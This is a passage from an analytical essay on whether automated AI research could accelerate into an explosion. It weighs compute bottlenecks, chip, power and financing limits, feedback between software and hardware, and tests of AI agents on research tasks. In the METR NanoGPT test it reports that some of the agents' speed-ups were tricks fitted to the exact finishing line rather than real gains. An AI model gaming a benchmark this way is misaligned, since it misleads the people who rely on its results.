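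Even within Davidson's range, σ makes more difference than he suggests. With a thousand times the labour, effort rises about 32-fold at σ = 1 but only tenfold at σ = 0.83. Davidson regards this as a small difference in the early stages. But at σ = 0.83, once labour had grown that much, r would have to exceed 5 for research to keep accelerating, unless experiments also became cheaper.

His most important argument is therefore that researchers can reduce the compute each experiment needs. They can use better algorithms to train an equally capable model with less compute, and they can learn to predict from much smaller runs how a method will perform at full scale.

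Gundlach and colleagues' work is a good example of extrapolating from small models. Using models far smaller than any modern chatbot, they estimated that the Transformer had a 77-fold advantage at 2017's scale, close to the 60-fold figure from an analysis of published models. But they already knew that the Transformer had succeeded, whereas a laboratory has to pick the winner from many untested ideas. The faulty rule about model size also came from extrapolation. Researchers at OpenAI had based it on models that were too small, among other mistakes, and the error became more expensive as training runs grew.

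Some methods may not work on small models at all. In reinforcement learning, a model has to succeed at least occasionally before training can reward its successes, so Forethought thinks the technique behind today's reasoning models probably works very poorly below a certain scale. Researchers could hardly have developed it by experimenting on GPT-2. Gundlach and colleagues add that some algorithms might reduce performance at small scales but improve it at large ones, so researchers who tested them only on small models would reject them.

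Davidson replies that if near-frontier experiments were essential, progress should already have slowed. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world can run fewer such experiments than it could a decade ago. Yet measured algorithmic progress has continued. This is a strong argument against a σ close to zero, but Gundlach and colleagues' results weaken it. Efficiency can keep rising as experiments become scarce if existing algorithms help more in larger runs.

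A company could also aim for smaller models. If it cut the compute for its largest training run tenfold, it could do ten times as many experiments at any given fraction of that run's size. Algorithmic progress would make up for the lost training compute in about two years if efficiency tripled every year. The trade would be a good one if research then became many times faster and the smaller models could still learn what the company wanted to teach them.

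Davidson estimates a 10 to 40 per cent chance of an explosion despite limited compute. He counts it as an explosion if software alone achieves the equivalent of a 100,000-fold increase in training compute in less than a year. He thinks compute is more likely to stop an explosion after several orders of magnitude of progress than at the beginning.

### Slow corporations

Another way to judge the limit is to imagine taking labour away. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland compare three fictional companies with the same total compute. NormalCorp resembles a future frontier laboratory and works for a year. SlowCorp has a week, a fifth of NormalCorp's staff and nobody better than today's median researcher. AutomatedCorp has 50 years, 50 times NormalCorp's staff and only world-class researchers. It represents a laboratory with 200,000 AI researchers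 who think 50 times as fast as people.

They guess that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match SlowCorp's progress. They argue that if having so much less labour slows progress at least tenfold, AutomatedCorp's much larger workforce should speed it up by at least as much. Their best guess is a factor of 20. Anyone who thinks automation would barely speed up research would need to explain why SlowCorp would be so badly handicapped.

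If σ is low, cutting labour reduces research effort much more than adding labour increases it. At σ = 0.7, cutting labour by a factor of 50 reduces effort about 15-fold, but raising it 50-fold increases effort only 3.4-fold. At σ = 1, effort changes about sevenfold in both directions. The thought experiment is therefore most persuasive to readers who already think σ is close to 1. Greenblatt and Lifland discuss a version of this objection, in which a farmer with a fixed amount of land would lose most of the wheat crop with a hundredth of the water but gain little from a hundred times as much.

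One reply is that AI research can work with a wide range of ratios of compute to researchers, because its compute has grown more than ten-million-fold since the image-recognition network AlexNet in 2012. But researchers had more than a decade to adapt their methods to that growth, and the number of near-frontier experiments did not grow with compute.

Their better reply is to imagine a species that has our chips but thinks 50 times more slowly. Its researchers might worry that thinking at human speed would hardly help them, but they would be wrong if SlowCorp really would be badly handicapped. Unless there is something special about human speed, we should not assume that thinking faster would hardly help us. The argument is more convincing for researchers' speed and quality than for their numbers. Companies choose how many people to hire for each chip, so they may well be close to the point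 where more staff would add little, but they cannot hire a researcher who thinks 50 times as fast.

Davidson cites a survey that gives some further evidence that the quality of researchers matters. Eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher were as good as the best at their company instead of the median, and their median answer was six times. This is a tiny sample of guesses, but estimates based on staff numbers leave out this kind of improvement.

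Greenblatt and Lifland also assume that AutomatedCorp can run experiments with much less compute than before. In their illustration, training a model roughly as capable as GPT-4 takes 100 of Nvidia's H100 chips about a week. A company with ten million H100s could use a tenth of them to train more than half a million such models a year. That would be plenty if researchers could learn most of what they needed from GPT-4-level models, but it would be of limited use if the next improvements only worked in much larger ones.

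Greenblatt and Lifland think that if automation made algorithmic progress more than 20 times as fast, it would be hard to avoid at least three years' worth of AI progress in the first year. They accept that diminishing returns could slow progress soon afterwards.

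## Chips, power and construction

Companies can add to their stock of chips. If better AI also speeds up the supply of computing power, software and hardware together might sustain an acceleration that software alone could not. But while a better algorithm can run on every chip a company already owns, a better chip makes no difference until a factory has produced it and a data centre has the power to run it.

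### The growth of compute in late 2026

Epoch AI estimates that the world's total AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling every seven months. By January 2026 it had passed the equivalent of 15 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*.

Recent sales point to slower growth in the stock of compute. The compute in the chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023, but Epoch AI finds that it has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The stock could still grow faster than sales because the 2023 surge had made sales so large relative to the existing stock. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock's growth will fall towards the same rate. Sales growth may have slowed further, but the evidence is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips, as Nvidia had not yet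 recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of July.

| Measure | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Total AI compute, since 2022 | 3.3-fold | 7 months |
| Compute sold each quarter, in 2023 | about 6-fold | 5 months |
| Compute sold each quarter, since 2024 | about 2.5-fold | 9 months |
| Compute at the largest single site, since August 2024 | 3.3-fold | 7 months |
| Power capacity at the largest single site, since mid-2024 | 2.3-fold | 10 months |

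Chip output can jump in the short run. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, Broadcom doubled the compute it shipped in TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts the rise in the number of chips at about 65 per cent, and the rest of the increase in compute came from a shift to more powerful chips.

The number of AI researchers that new chips can run depends on memory and communication between chips, as well as raw compute. On an index that accounts for memory and communication, capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute grew 2.6-fold. The potential supply of AI labour has therefore been growing faster than the compute available for experiments. If labour is a poor substitute for experiments, much of that extra capacity will do little for research.

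A laboratory can also increase its computing power faster than the industry does by taking a larger share of the chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. Most of that stock is still outside the leading laboratories, so they could keep growing quickly for some time after total supply slows, though this is a one-time gain.

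### From silicon to a working data centre

A leading AI chip has three main components: a logic die that does the calculations, stacks of high-bandwidth memory that hold the data, and advanced packaging that joins them. The packaging places the die and memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon, with far denser wiring than conventional packaging allows. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* reports that all three have been in tight supply since 2023.

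The worst shortage has moved, however. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* identifies packaging as the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025. Epoch AI estimates that between the start of 2024 and the end of 2025, memory's share of spending on components rose from 52 to 63 per cent, while packaging's fell from 19 to 15 per cent. A memory shortage would raise memory's share, but so would putting more memory on each chip.

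AI companies can expand their supply of some components much more easily than others. In 2025, the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90 per cent of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, but only about 12 per cent of advanced logic production, according to Epoch AI. In principle, they could get up to eight times as many logic dies by outbidding the makers of phones and other computers. They have almost no other buyers to outbid for memory and packaging, so making many more AI chips would require new production lines for these components, or chip designs that need less of them.

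New chip production lines need buildings, specialised machines and trained technicians, and the machines' suppliers have limited capacity. A leading-edge chip plant takes years to build and equip. In the meantime, AI can help engineers get more from existing machines.

Finished chips then have to reach a working data centre. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* allows for a lag between when Nvidia records a sale and when OpenAI can use the chips. Chips are light and valuable enough to send by air, so most of this lag probably comes from assembling servers and preparing buildings.

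The largest data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, which tracks them through satellite images and permits. Developers can start building long before the chips arrive, so the total wait is shorter than the sum of the stages, but it still depends on the slowest one.

AI can shorten each stage mainly by speeding up the part that happens on a computer:

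| Stage | Work that AI could speed up | What still has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Circuit layout, simulation, checking for errors | Plants make test chips, and engineers measure them |
| Chip plants | Layout, fault-finding, production schedules | Builders put up clean rooms, and suppliers deliver and install machines |
| Memory and packaging | Higher yields, designs that use less of both | Manufacturers add production lines |
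| Data centres | Site searches, engineering drawings, purchasing | Authorities grant permits, and crews lay foundations and install cooling |
| Power | Grid studies, permit applications, shifting demand to quieter hours | Utilities build lines and substations, or developers install generators |

The history of chip-design software suggests caution about the middle column, because automating the drafting did not make chip density double any faster.

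### Power, money and politics

AI computing already draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, comparable to the consumption of New York state. The largest site's computing capacity has doubled every seven months and its power capacity every ten, which implies that compute per watt has improved by roughly 40 per cent a year. Developers can generate power on site to avoid waiting for a grid connection, but then they need turbines, fuel and permits.

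Financing has been easier to obtain than chips. An Epoch AI case study of Anthropic concluded in August 2026 that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in frontier compute. But a single site in New Carlisle, Indiana, with about 1.1 gigawatts of power and the equivalent of 700,000 H100s, cost about $35 billion by Epoch AI's estimate, and other sites have since surpassed it in size.

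Epoch AI also projected in June that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. These five companies held around 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Once spending exceeds operating cash flow, they have to draw down reserves, borrow or raise money from investors to fund further growth. That makes construction more vulnerable to a fall in investor confidence, even if every factory and power line is ready.

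Other limits are political. Since 2022, 72 per cent of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China makes itself. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. US restrictions on exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment contribute to this gap. A government could relax such restrictions, or refuse a permit for a data centre, in a day. Building a memory plant takes much longer whatever the budget, although more money can redirect existing supply. Physical limits therefore matter most to whether an acceleration could reinforce itself.

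### When software and hardware speed each other up

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model an economy in which progress in one field makes research in others more productive. Better software produces more AI labour from the same chips. Some of that labour can design better hardware, which runs more AI labour to improve software further. In a second feedback loop, AI raises economic output, and companies invest part of it in more compute.

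A simplified example with two sectors shows why the combination matters. Spending on chips is fixed, so the amount of AI labour is proportional to software efficiency multiplied by compute per dollar. Suppose software research has an r of 1.2 and AI supplies half of the effort, which gives the software loop a strength of 0.6. Hardware research has an r of 5, in line with the historical record for chip density, but AI supplies only a tenth of the effort, so the hardware loop has a strength of 0.5. Either loop would fade if the other sector made no progress.

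The feedback effects through software efficiency and compute per dollar have a combined strength of 1.1. Ten per cent more AI labour eventually raises software efficiency by 6 per cent and compute per dollar by 5 per cent, compared with what they would otherwise have been. The same budget can then run about 11 per cent more AI labour, so the second round starts with a bigger gain than the first.

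| Gain in AI labour, in per cent | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only software responds | 10 | 6.0 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| Only hardware responds | 10 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| Both respond | 10 | 11.0 | 12.1 | 13.3 | 14.6 |

The strengths can be added because both kinds of progress increase the same AI workforce, which serves both sectors. (The table adds small percentages instead of compounding them.) Real sectors help each other unequally, so the general condition uses a matrix. In Cunningham and colleagues' version, each entry measures how much a 1 per cent rise in one accumulated input, such as algorithms or training compute, speeds up the accumulation of another. Acceleration sustains itself if the matrix's dominant eigenvalue exceeds 1, which means that for some mix of inputs, a 1 per cent rise in all of them speeds up their accumulation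 by more than 1 per cent.

Simply adding the strengths of the software and hardware loops understates the effect of better hardware, which allows more experiments as well as more AI labour. On Ho and Whitfill's figures, with compute counted as a research input, the software loop has a strength of only about 0.3 on fixed chips. If hardware progress increased only AI labour, the hardware loop would need a strength of about 0.7 to take the total past the threshold. Counting the extra experiments lowers that requirement to about 0.4. A shortage of experiment compute that would stop a software-only explosion may therefore be less of an obstacle if hardware improves at the same time.

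### The loop through investment

Output adds a third loop to the example. Suppose that 1 per cent more AI labour raises output by 0.1 per cent, and that companies always spend the same share of output on chips. Spending on chips then also rises by 0.1 per cent in the long run, which adds 0.1 to the total strength. Two research sectors with a combined strength of 0.95 would then reach 1.05, which is over the threshold.

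Cunningham and colleagues divide the investment loop into two parts. In the first, higher output pays for more training compute and produces more data, which improve AI capabilities even without better algorithms. In the second, higher output pays for experiments and for running AI researchers, who find better algorithms. The output can be a country's GDP or one company's revenue. A successful AI company can buy more chips without noticeably changing their price, so its loop can work long before AI has much effect on the national economy.

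Davidson and colleagues calibrate their condition using labour's share of income today, how quickly research gets harder in each technology, and the share of tasks AI has taken over in each sector. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a summary for general readers by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, reports that the economy's steady growth rate doubles once AI performs 8 per cent of tasks in every sector, and that growth becomes explosive at 13 per cent. Explosive growth here means output growing faster than exponentially, which is a different standard from compressing years of AI progress into months.

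The threshold is so low mainly because research on hardware has been so productive. Automating a task in hardware research does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating one in the production of final goods. By the simple sum above, a threshold of 13 per cent implies that the loops would have a combined strength of roughly 7.7 if AI did all the work. Hardware would account for most of this if its r were 6, which is within the range of historical estimates. But those estimates may be too high, and if the true figure were 3, the threshold would rise to about 21 per cent.

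Davidson and colleagues note that output may take many decades to reach infinity if the loops are only just past the threshold. In their illustrative simulation, full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation elsewhere lead to a singularity, their term for infinite output, within six years. The simple sum shows why the 5 per cent matters so much. Full automation gives the software loop a strength equal to its r, which may be close to 1, and automating 5 per cent of hardware research, with an r of 6, adds another 0.3.

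Both the 13 per cent threshold and the six-year figure come from a model that leaves out bottlenecks by setting the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 1. At lower values, the feedback loops weaken as AI labour accumulates, which Davidson and colleagues call endogenous dampening. They consider such bottlenecks important, but also show that AI can offset the effect by taking over new tasks fast enough. Their result is then much less surprising, because it depends on AI continuing to take over the tasks that hold back the rest, many of which are physical in the case of hardware.

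### A slow physical stage

Even if hardware and software pass the threshold together, the physical stage can determine how fast they accelerate. In the two-sector example, suppose each round of software improvement takes six months and better hardware takes three years to reach data centres. An initial 10 per cent gain in AI labour leads to successive software gains of 6, 3.6 and 2.2 per cent, and so on. By the end of the third year, AI labour is about 24 per cent above its old path, but the latest six-monthly gain is below half a per cent, so to an observer the process would look like a single jump that had ended.

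When the new chips arrive, after three years of work by a larger AI workforce, they raise AI labour by about 12.5 per cent and set off a second, larger burst of software progress. Each burst is 1.25 times as big as the one before, so progress accelerates, but the bursts take about nine years to double in size. If the hardware loop had a strength of 0.3 instead of 0.5, each burst would be three-quarters as big as the last and the process would fade.

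The example assumes that software cannot sustain acceleration alone. If it can, slow factories will not matter until progress depends on more compute. Chan and colleagues' estimate of 17 months for a tenfold faster pace, for example, is less time than many large data centres take to go from empty land to opening. Sites that companies planned before the acceleration might still open in time to help.

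Better chips also spread more slowly when construction slows, so the hardware loop is weakest then. When compute grows 3.3-fold a year, about 70 per cent of the stock is less than a year old, so a new design can soon supply most of the world's compute. If the stock grew by 20 per cent a year and companies kept their old chips, the new design would supply only a sixth of it after a year.

### Whether the economy can pay

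Cunningham and colleagues name power, capital and the growth of the wider economy as possible limits on compute. The pace of economic growth could slow AI progress even if every technical problem were solved. According to Epoch AI, investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking reached 1.4 per cent of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7 per cent before the AI boom.

If companies doubled this spending every year, and each dollar bought 40 per cent more compute than the year before, sales of compute would grow 2.8-fold a year, slightly faster than they have since 2024. After four years, the spending would equal about 22 per cent of today's US GDP. If it could then grow only as fast as the economy, at 3 per cent a year, sales of compute would double every 23 months instead of every eight. AI progress would also slow unless algorithms improved enough to compensate.

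The investment loop could prevent this if AI made the economy grow much faster, but there is little sign of that yet. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise output by 0.8 per cent over the next three. If compute kept growing 3.3-fold a year, it would grow about 36-fold in that time. Each doubling would then come with only about 0.15 per cent more output, far too little to pay for the next.

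That comparison probably understates the long-run effect, because firms take years to reorganise around a new technology and future AI systems may do much more. It still suggests that the loop through GDP is very weak today. The loop is much stronger through AI companies' own budgets. Their revenue has roughly tripled each year, not far behind the growth in compute, but it started as a tiny fraction of the economy and cannot grow faster than the economy indefinitely.

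Revenue also measures only part of AI's value. Experiments in which people say how much they would have to be paid to give up chatbots suggest that users gain considerably more than they pay. Companies could perhaps charge more, but they can't buy chips with the value that users enjoy for free. For now, investors fund much of the spending because they expect future revenue. Compute can therefore grow well ahead of the economic benefits for a while, then slow abruptly if those benefits take too long.

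### Robots in factories and on building sites

AI may also take on physical work. If robots could build chip plants, lay cables and assemble more robots, investment could increase the supply of physical labour, just as chips increase the supply of AI labour. AI would then take over the tasks that slow growth in Davidson and colleagues' model, and the extra output could pay for more compute.

Robots would help some stages more than others. Machines already carry wafers around modern chip plants, where much of the time goes on processing steps. More robots would not make those steps faster, though they could help to build additional plants. Data-centre construction and electrical work have far more manual labour for robots to replace, but robots would not shorten the public hearings.

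There is little evidence that this change is under way. Most of the executives reported no change in employment or productivity, and their answers cover AI of every kind. AI may also be slower to learn practical skills, such as wiring a building, than research skills, because it lacks the training data. Even if it caught up quickly, the robots would still have to be made in factories that people had built.

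Self-reproducing industry might also grow more slowly than the chip industry does now. If robots, their factories and their power supply could together make a complete copy of themselves every two years, physical output would grow by 41 per cent a year. That would transform the economy, but sales of AI compute already grow 2.5-fold a year, because chip companies improve their designs and can draw workers, materials and electricity from an economy many times their size. If chip designs stopped improving and there were no more resources to draw in, the entire physical chain would have to copy itself every nine months to keep up that pace.

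## Tests of AI agents on research tasks

A laboratory can use a new AI system for research as soon as the system has been trained and tested, whereas chip plants and robot factories take years to build. How much this saves depends on what the system can do and what it costs to run. Researchers have begun to measure both by giving AI agents research tasks and comparing their results with people's.

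### The developer trials

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial in which 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, with AI allowed on some tasks and not on others. The developers took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed, although they had expected it to save 24 per cent of their time and still believed afterwards that it had saved 20 per cent.

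The slowdown measured in the first trial is now out of date, but the gap between what developers believed and what the trial measured is still a good reason to distrust people's own estimates. In a February follow-up, METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced working time by 18 per cent for developers from the first trial and by 4 per cent for new recruits. Both confidence intervals include no change, and the interval for the returning developers runs from a 38 per cent reduction to a 9 per cent increase.

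The true saving was probably larger. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), some developers declined to take part or left some of their work out of the study, presumably because they did not want to work without AI. METR now considers this kind of trial unreliable. Even a reliable one would measure only developers' time, not the cost of compute.

### What a one per cent speed-up costs

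In July, METR (2026) proposed a measure, the "expenditure horizon", that puts all these costs in dollars. It is the budget at which people and an AI agent make equal progress improving the same program when each has that much to spend. So far, agents have tended to do better with smaller budgets and people with larger ones.

METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Contestants set 82 records between May 2024 and April 2026 and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. In an earlier note, METR (2026) argued that such contests make good yardsticks because the task resembles real AI research and the many entries give a rough sense of how much human effort went into them.

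Two leading contestants told METR they had spent about 142 hours on six records, which together made training 9.8 per cent faster. That is about 14 hours for each 1 per cent. METR also had an AI model estimate the hours behind every record from the record's code and discussion, then scaled up the estimates because they were too low for those six. This gave about 16 hours for each 1 per cent, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

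The true figure could be much higher, because one contestant also spent about 500 hours over a year thinking and chatting about ideas, or another 28 hours for each of his 18 records. Counting such time would roughly double the human cost.

METR then gave six AI models five days and up to $10,000 each to spend on running the model and on experiments. The models started from a record set in March 2026, a training time of about 86 seconds. When METR re-ran their solutions, the gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. The other four models had expenditure horizons of $600 to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, making training about 1.5 per cent faster, and GPT-5.5 made it about 1 per cent faster. The contest's maintainer would have accepted only 60 per cent of Claude Opus 4.8's gain and 50 per cent of GPT-5.5's, partly because some of the changes were tricks fitted to the exact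 finishing line.

The horizons depend heavily on the estimate of human cost:

| Assumed human cost of a 1 per cent speed-up | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

This comparison comes close to measuring the cost per unit of research effort. Progress alone isn't enough to measure it, because either expensive work or hard problems could cause a slow month. Here people and agents face the same problem from about the same starting point, so its difficulty largely cancels out. When people do the work, the 16 hours needed for a 1 per cent speed-up cost about $2,500. If Opus 4.8 spent its full $10,000, it did the same amount of work for about $6,700 on average. It was cheaper than people for the first $3,300 but nearly three times as expensive over the whole run, so the cost of AI research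 effort depends on how much the agent spends.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents, because their costs include experiments and the human costs do not. But the two contestants each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on chips for all their records, so including that spending would raise the human costs by perhaps a tenth. Experiments made up 70 to 90 per cent of the cost of most agent runs, which METR attributes to an inefficient set-up that kept 32 H100s available at all times. METR doubts that the agents would have found much more if experiments had been cheaper.

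The test has other limits. The starting program already contained some improvements made by AI, which left less for the agents to find. METR tested agents working alone, but people and agents working together might do better than either alone. METR also could not rule out that the developers had trained their models on this contest. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* adds that the newest models could produce different results.

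Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reports a result far more favourable to AI. It estimates that frontier models complete tasks for roughly 3 per cent of the human cost, even when the tasks are so long that the models succeed only half the time. This is compatible with the NanoGPT result, because Redwood's figure is for tasks that a model can finish, whereas the NanoGPT agents kept spending after they had found most of what they could.

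METR also noticed that the human hours needed for each 1 per cent cut in training time hardly changed as it fell from three minutes to one and a half. In the Jones equation, this would mean a β close to zero, with ideas barely getting harder to find. If that held for AI research in general, r would be very high. METR doubts that it would hold over a wider range, and most of the hours are rough estimates from an AI model.

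### Low apples and high apples

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) explains why an agent might make early progress at low cost and then stall. It compares an agent to a robot that picks apples quickly but can reach only the lower branches. People pick more slowly but can reach the whole tree.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program has 100 possible improvements of equal value, and agents can find only 40 of them. Agents find half of what remains of those 40 for every $10,000 spent on them, while people find half of all the remaining improvements for every $100,000 spent on them.

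| Amount spent | Improvements found by agents alone | Improvements found by people alone |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 20 | 7 |
| $20,000 | 30 | 13 |
| $30,000 | 35 | 19 |
| $50,000 | 39 | 29 |
| $73,000 | 40 | 40 |
| $100,000 | 40 | 50 |

The expenditure horizon is about $73,000, but a sensible company would switch from agents to people after about $26,000. By then the agents have found 33 improvements, and another dollar would find as much if spent on people. People would have needed about $58,000 to find those 33, so the agents have saved about $33,000. Spending a second $26,000 on the same agents would find fewer than six more improvements, so doubling the number of agents wouldn't replace twice as many people.

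Once people take over again, they find half of what remains for every $100,000 spent, as before. The agents have moved the project ahead without changing its later pace, so in the model, each generation of agents produces a one-time saving.

The Jones equation can't show this stall because it represents all knowledge as one number, A. Two programs can be equally efficient even if agents have already made all the easy improvements to one and people have made a mix of easy and hard improvements to the other. An agent would make much faster progress on the second program. A test result therefore depends on who worked on the program before, as well as on how good the agent is.

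Agents have found gains that people missed. Cunningham and Shetty describe an experiment in which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent work for about two days on code for training a small language model. The agent tried about 700 changes and kept about 20, which cut the time needed to reach GPT-2's level by around 11 per cent. Karpathy had not found these changes himself, but he didn't consider them groundbreaking research.

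It is very uncertain how much human work such a contribution is worth. For agents in March 2026, Cunningham and Shetty put it at about a week in one passage and about a month in another. On NanoGPT, the $3,300 horizon of Opus 4.8 corresponds to only 22 hours of human work at METR's assumed wage.

### When repeated stalls add up to growth

A better model can make harder discoveries, so each generation brings another jump in progress. These jumps become self-sustaining acceleration only if each generation's discoveries expand what the next can discover by more than the previous generation's did, without extra help from people.

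Suppose a new generation of agents can find ten improvements that were out of reach before. If using them lets the next generation find 12 more, and that ratio stays the same, progress accelerates. If the next generation finds only eight more, and that ratio stays the same, each generation finds fewer than the last and the total never exceeds 50. Cunningham and Shetty state the same condition for acceleration in terms of METR's time horizon. Each doubling of the horizon has to make agents good enough at optimisation to produce more than one doubling in the next generation.

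The condition fails if there are few improvements just above the agents' current reach, or if those improvements do little to make the next model more capable. The NanoGPT contest gives some reason to worry about the second. Its maintainer described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and thought them less useful for other models. By contrast, people invented the Muon optimizer, a method for adjusting a model's weights, for the contest. It cut training time by 21 per cent, and developers have since used it to train models thousands of times larger.

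The stalls may be hard to see from outside. Companies release new models often, and people's discoveries keep creating new easy gains for agents, so the jumps blend into a smooth curve. To find out whether the jumps are getting larger, researchers would need to give successive models the same starting program and let each one run until it stalled.

### Anthropic's internal tests

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test the company gives every model it releases, in which the model has to make the code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing fixed checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

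Anthropic says that a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast, and calls Claude superhuman at this part of research. But a fourfold speedup is two doublings, and Claude's 52-fold speedup is a little under six. A person who kept up the same pace would reach 52-fold in about 11 to 23 hours, though the later doublings would probably take longer. Anthropic reports neither a longer human attempt nor the cost of the AI runs, so nobody can calculate an expenditure horizon from these figures.

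The 52-times gain is much larger than the 1.5 per cent gain on NanoGPT largely because dozens of contestants had already improved the NanoGPT starting code. Anthropic warns in a footnote that the 52-times result depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that it is not a real-world training speed-up. Models may also have memorized published tricks. When METR started agents from a much older NanoGPT record, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply known improvements from later records.

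The rise from three to 52 is still strong evidence that models have become much better at optimising code against a clear target. It is weaker evidence about whether their gains help to build the next model, which is the other half of Cunningham and Shetty's condition.

Anthropic's second test concerns judgement. The company picked 129 moments from its researchers' sessions with Claude in early 2026 at which the researcher had taken a detour. It gave different models the work up to that point and had them propose a next step. Another copy of Claude, which was shown how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model's or the researcher's choice was better. It judged Claude Opus 4.5's choice better 51 per cent of the time and Mythos Preview's 64 per cent.

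Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researcher had gone wrong, so these figures don't mean that Claude has better judgement than the company's researchers. In a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher's choice was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. If, say, a quarter of all decisions were like the first set and the rest like the second, a model with scores of 64 and 20 per cent would make the better choice 31 per cent of the time. The improvement between models is more informative, but with 129 moments each score has a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

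Because Anthropic tested its own models, it could examine thousands of private research sessions that outsiders can't see. It also repeated one task over several generations of models, which shows a trend that a single study would miss. But Anthropic chose the tasks, used its own model as the judge and decided which results to publish, and it has a commercial interest in impressive ones. Its footnotes disclose the main weaknesses, which makes the figures more credible, but an independent group would have to repeat the tests to confirm them.

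### Two unpublished research questions

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on questions that have no score to maximise. They used the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The first was whether developers can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its internal weights. The second was how to build a detector that warns when a model for analysing tables becomes less accurate on new data. The answers were not online, so the agents could not look them up.

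For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for its own running costs, and further credits for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded its work as they would a conference submission. On a scale from 1 to 6, they gave its personality paper a 2 and its detector paper a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents handled the engineering well. They repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People only had to fix a bug in the software around the model, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. The original authors thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and similar to their own.

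The agents then gave up on those ideas too quickly. The personality agent had planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. The detector agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours based on small tests, then spent the 110 hours left before its original deadline on a paper arguing that such a detector couldn't work. One of the original authors called that conclusion "a huge leap".

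A copy of the model reviewed the agents' drafts in about 15 rounds and never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the objections that the human experts raised later. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. They had no good use for the remaining money, so cheaper AI labour would not have helped them.

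Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector question with GPT-5.6 Sol and its own standard software. The model found better data but used up its $3,000 in just over two days and failed in much the same way.

The sample is very small, with five runs on two questions, and two of those runs were pilots. The graders knew that AI had written the papers. They had already spent months answering the same questions in their own way, with far more computing power than the AI had. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's Fable 5 because the company limits that model's abilities in frontier AI research.

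They also disclose that some members of the core team are known for arguing that runaway self-improvement is unlikely to come soon. To limit the effect of their views, they collected predictions from 12 collaborators beforehand. The median collaborator gave the agents a 30 per cent chance of at least a weak acceptance, and nine out of 11 wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors. The grades were so low that biased grading is unlikely to have changed the verdict. But two questions are too few to show how often agents would fail on others, and the team's choice of questions may have affected the result more than the grading did.

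### From optimisation to open-ended research

In another Anthropic experiment, from April 2026, Claude agents came up with their own ideas for how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Each method was scored by how much of the gap between poor and ideal supervision it closed. Two researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute, but their method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

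Those agents devised every experiment themselves, as the agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues had to. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, so the agents always knew whether an idea had worked. This suggests that agents can be inventive when they get a quick and reliable score, and struggle when they have to judge for themselves whether a result matters or whether a failed test was too small.

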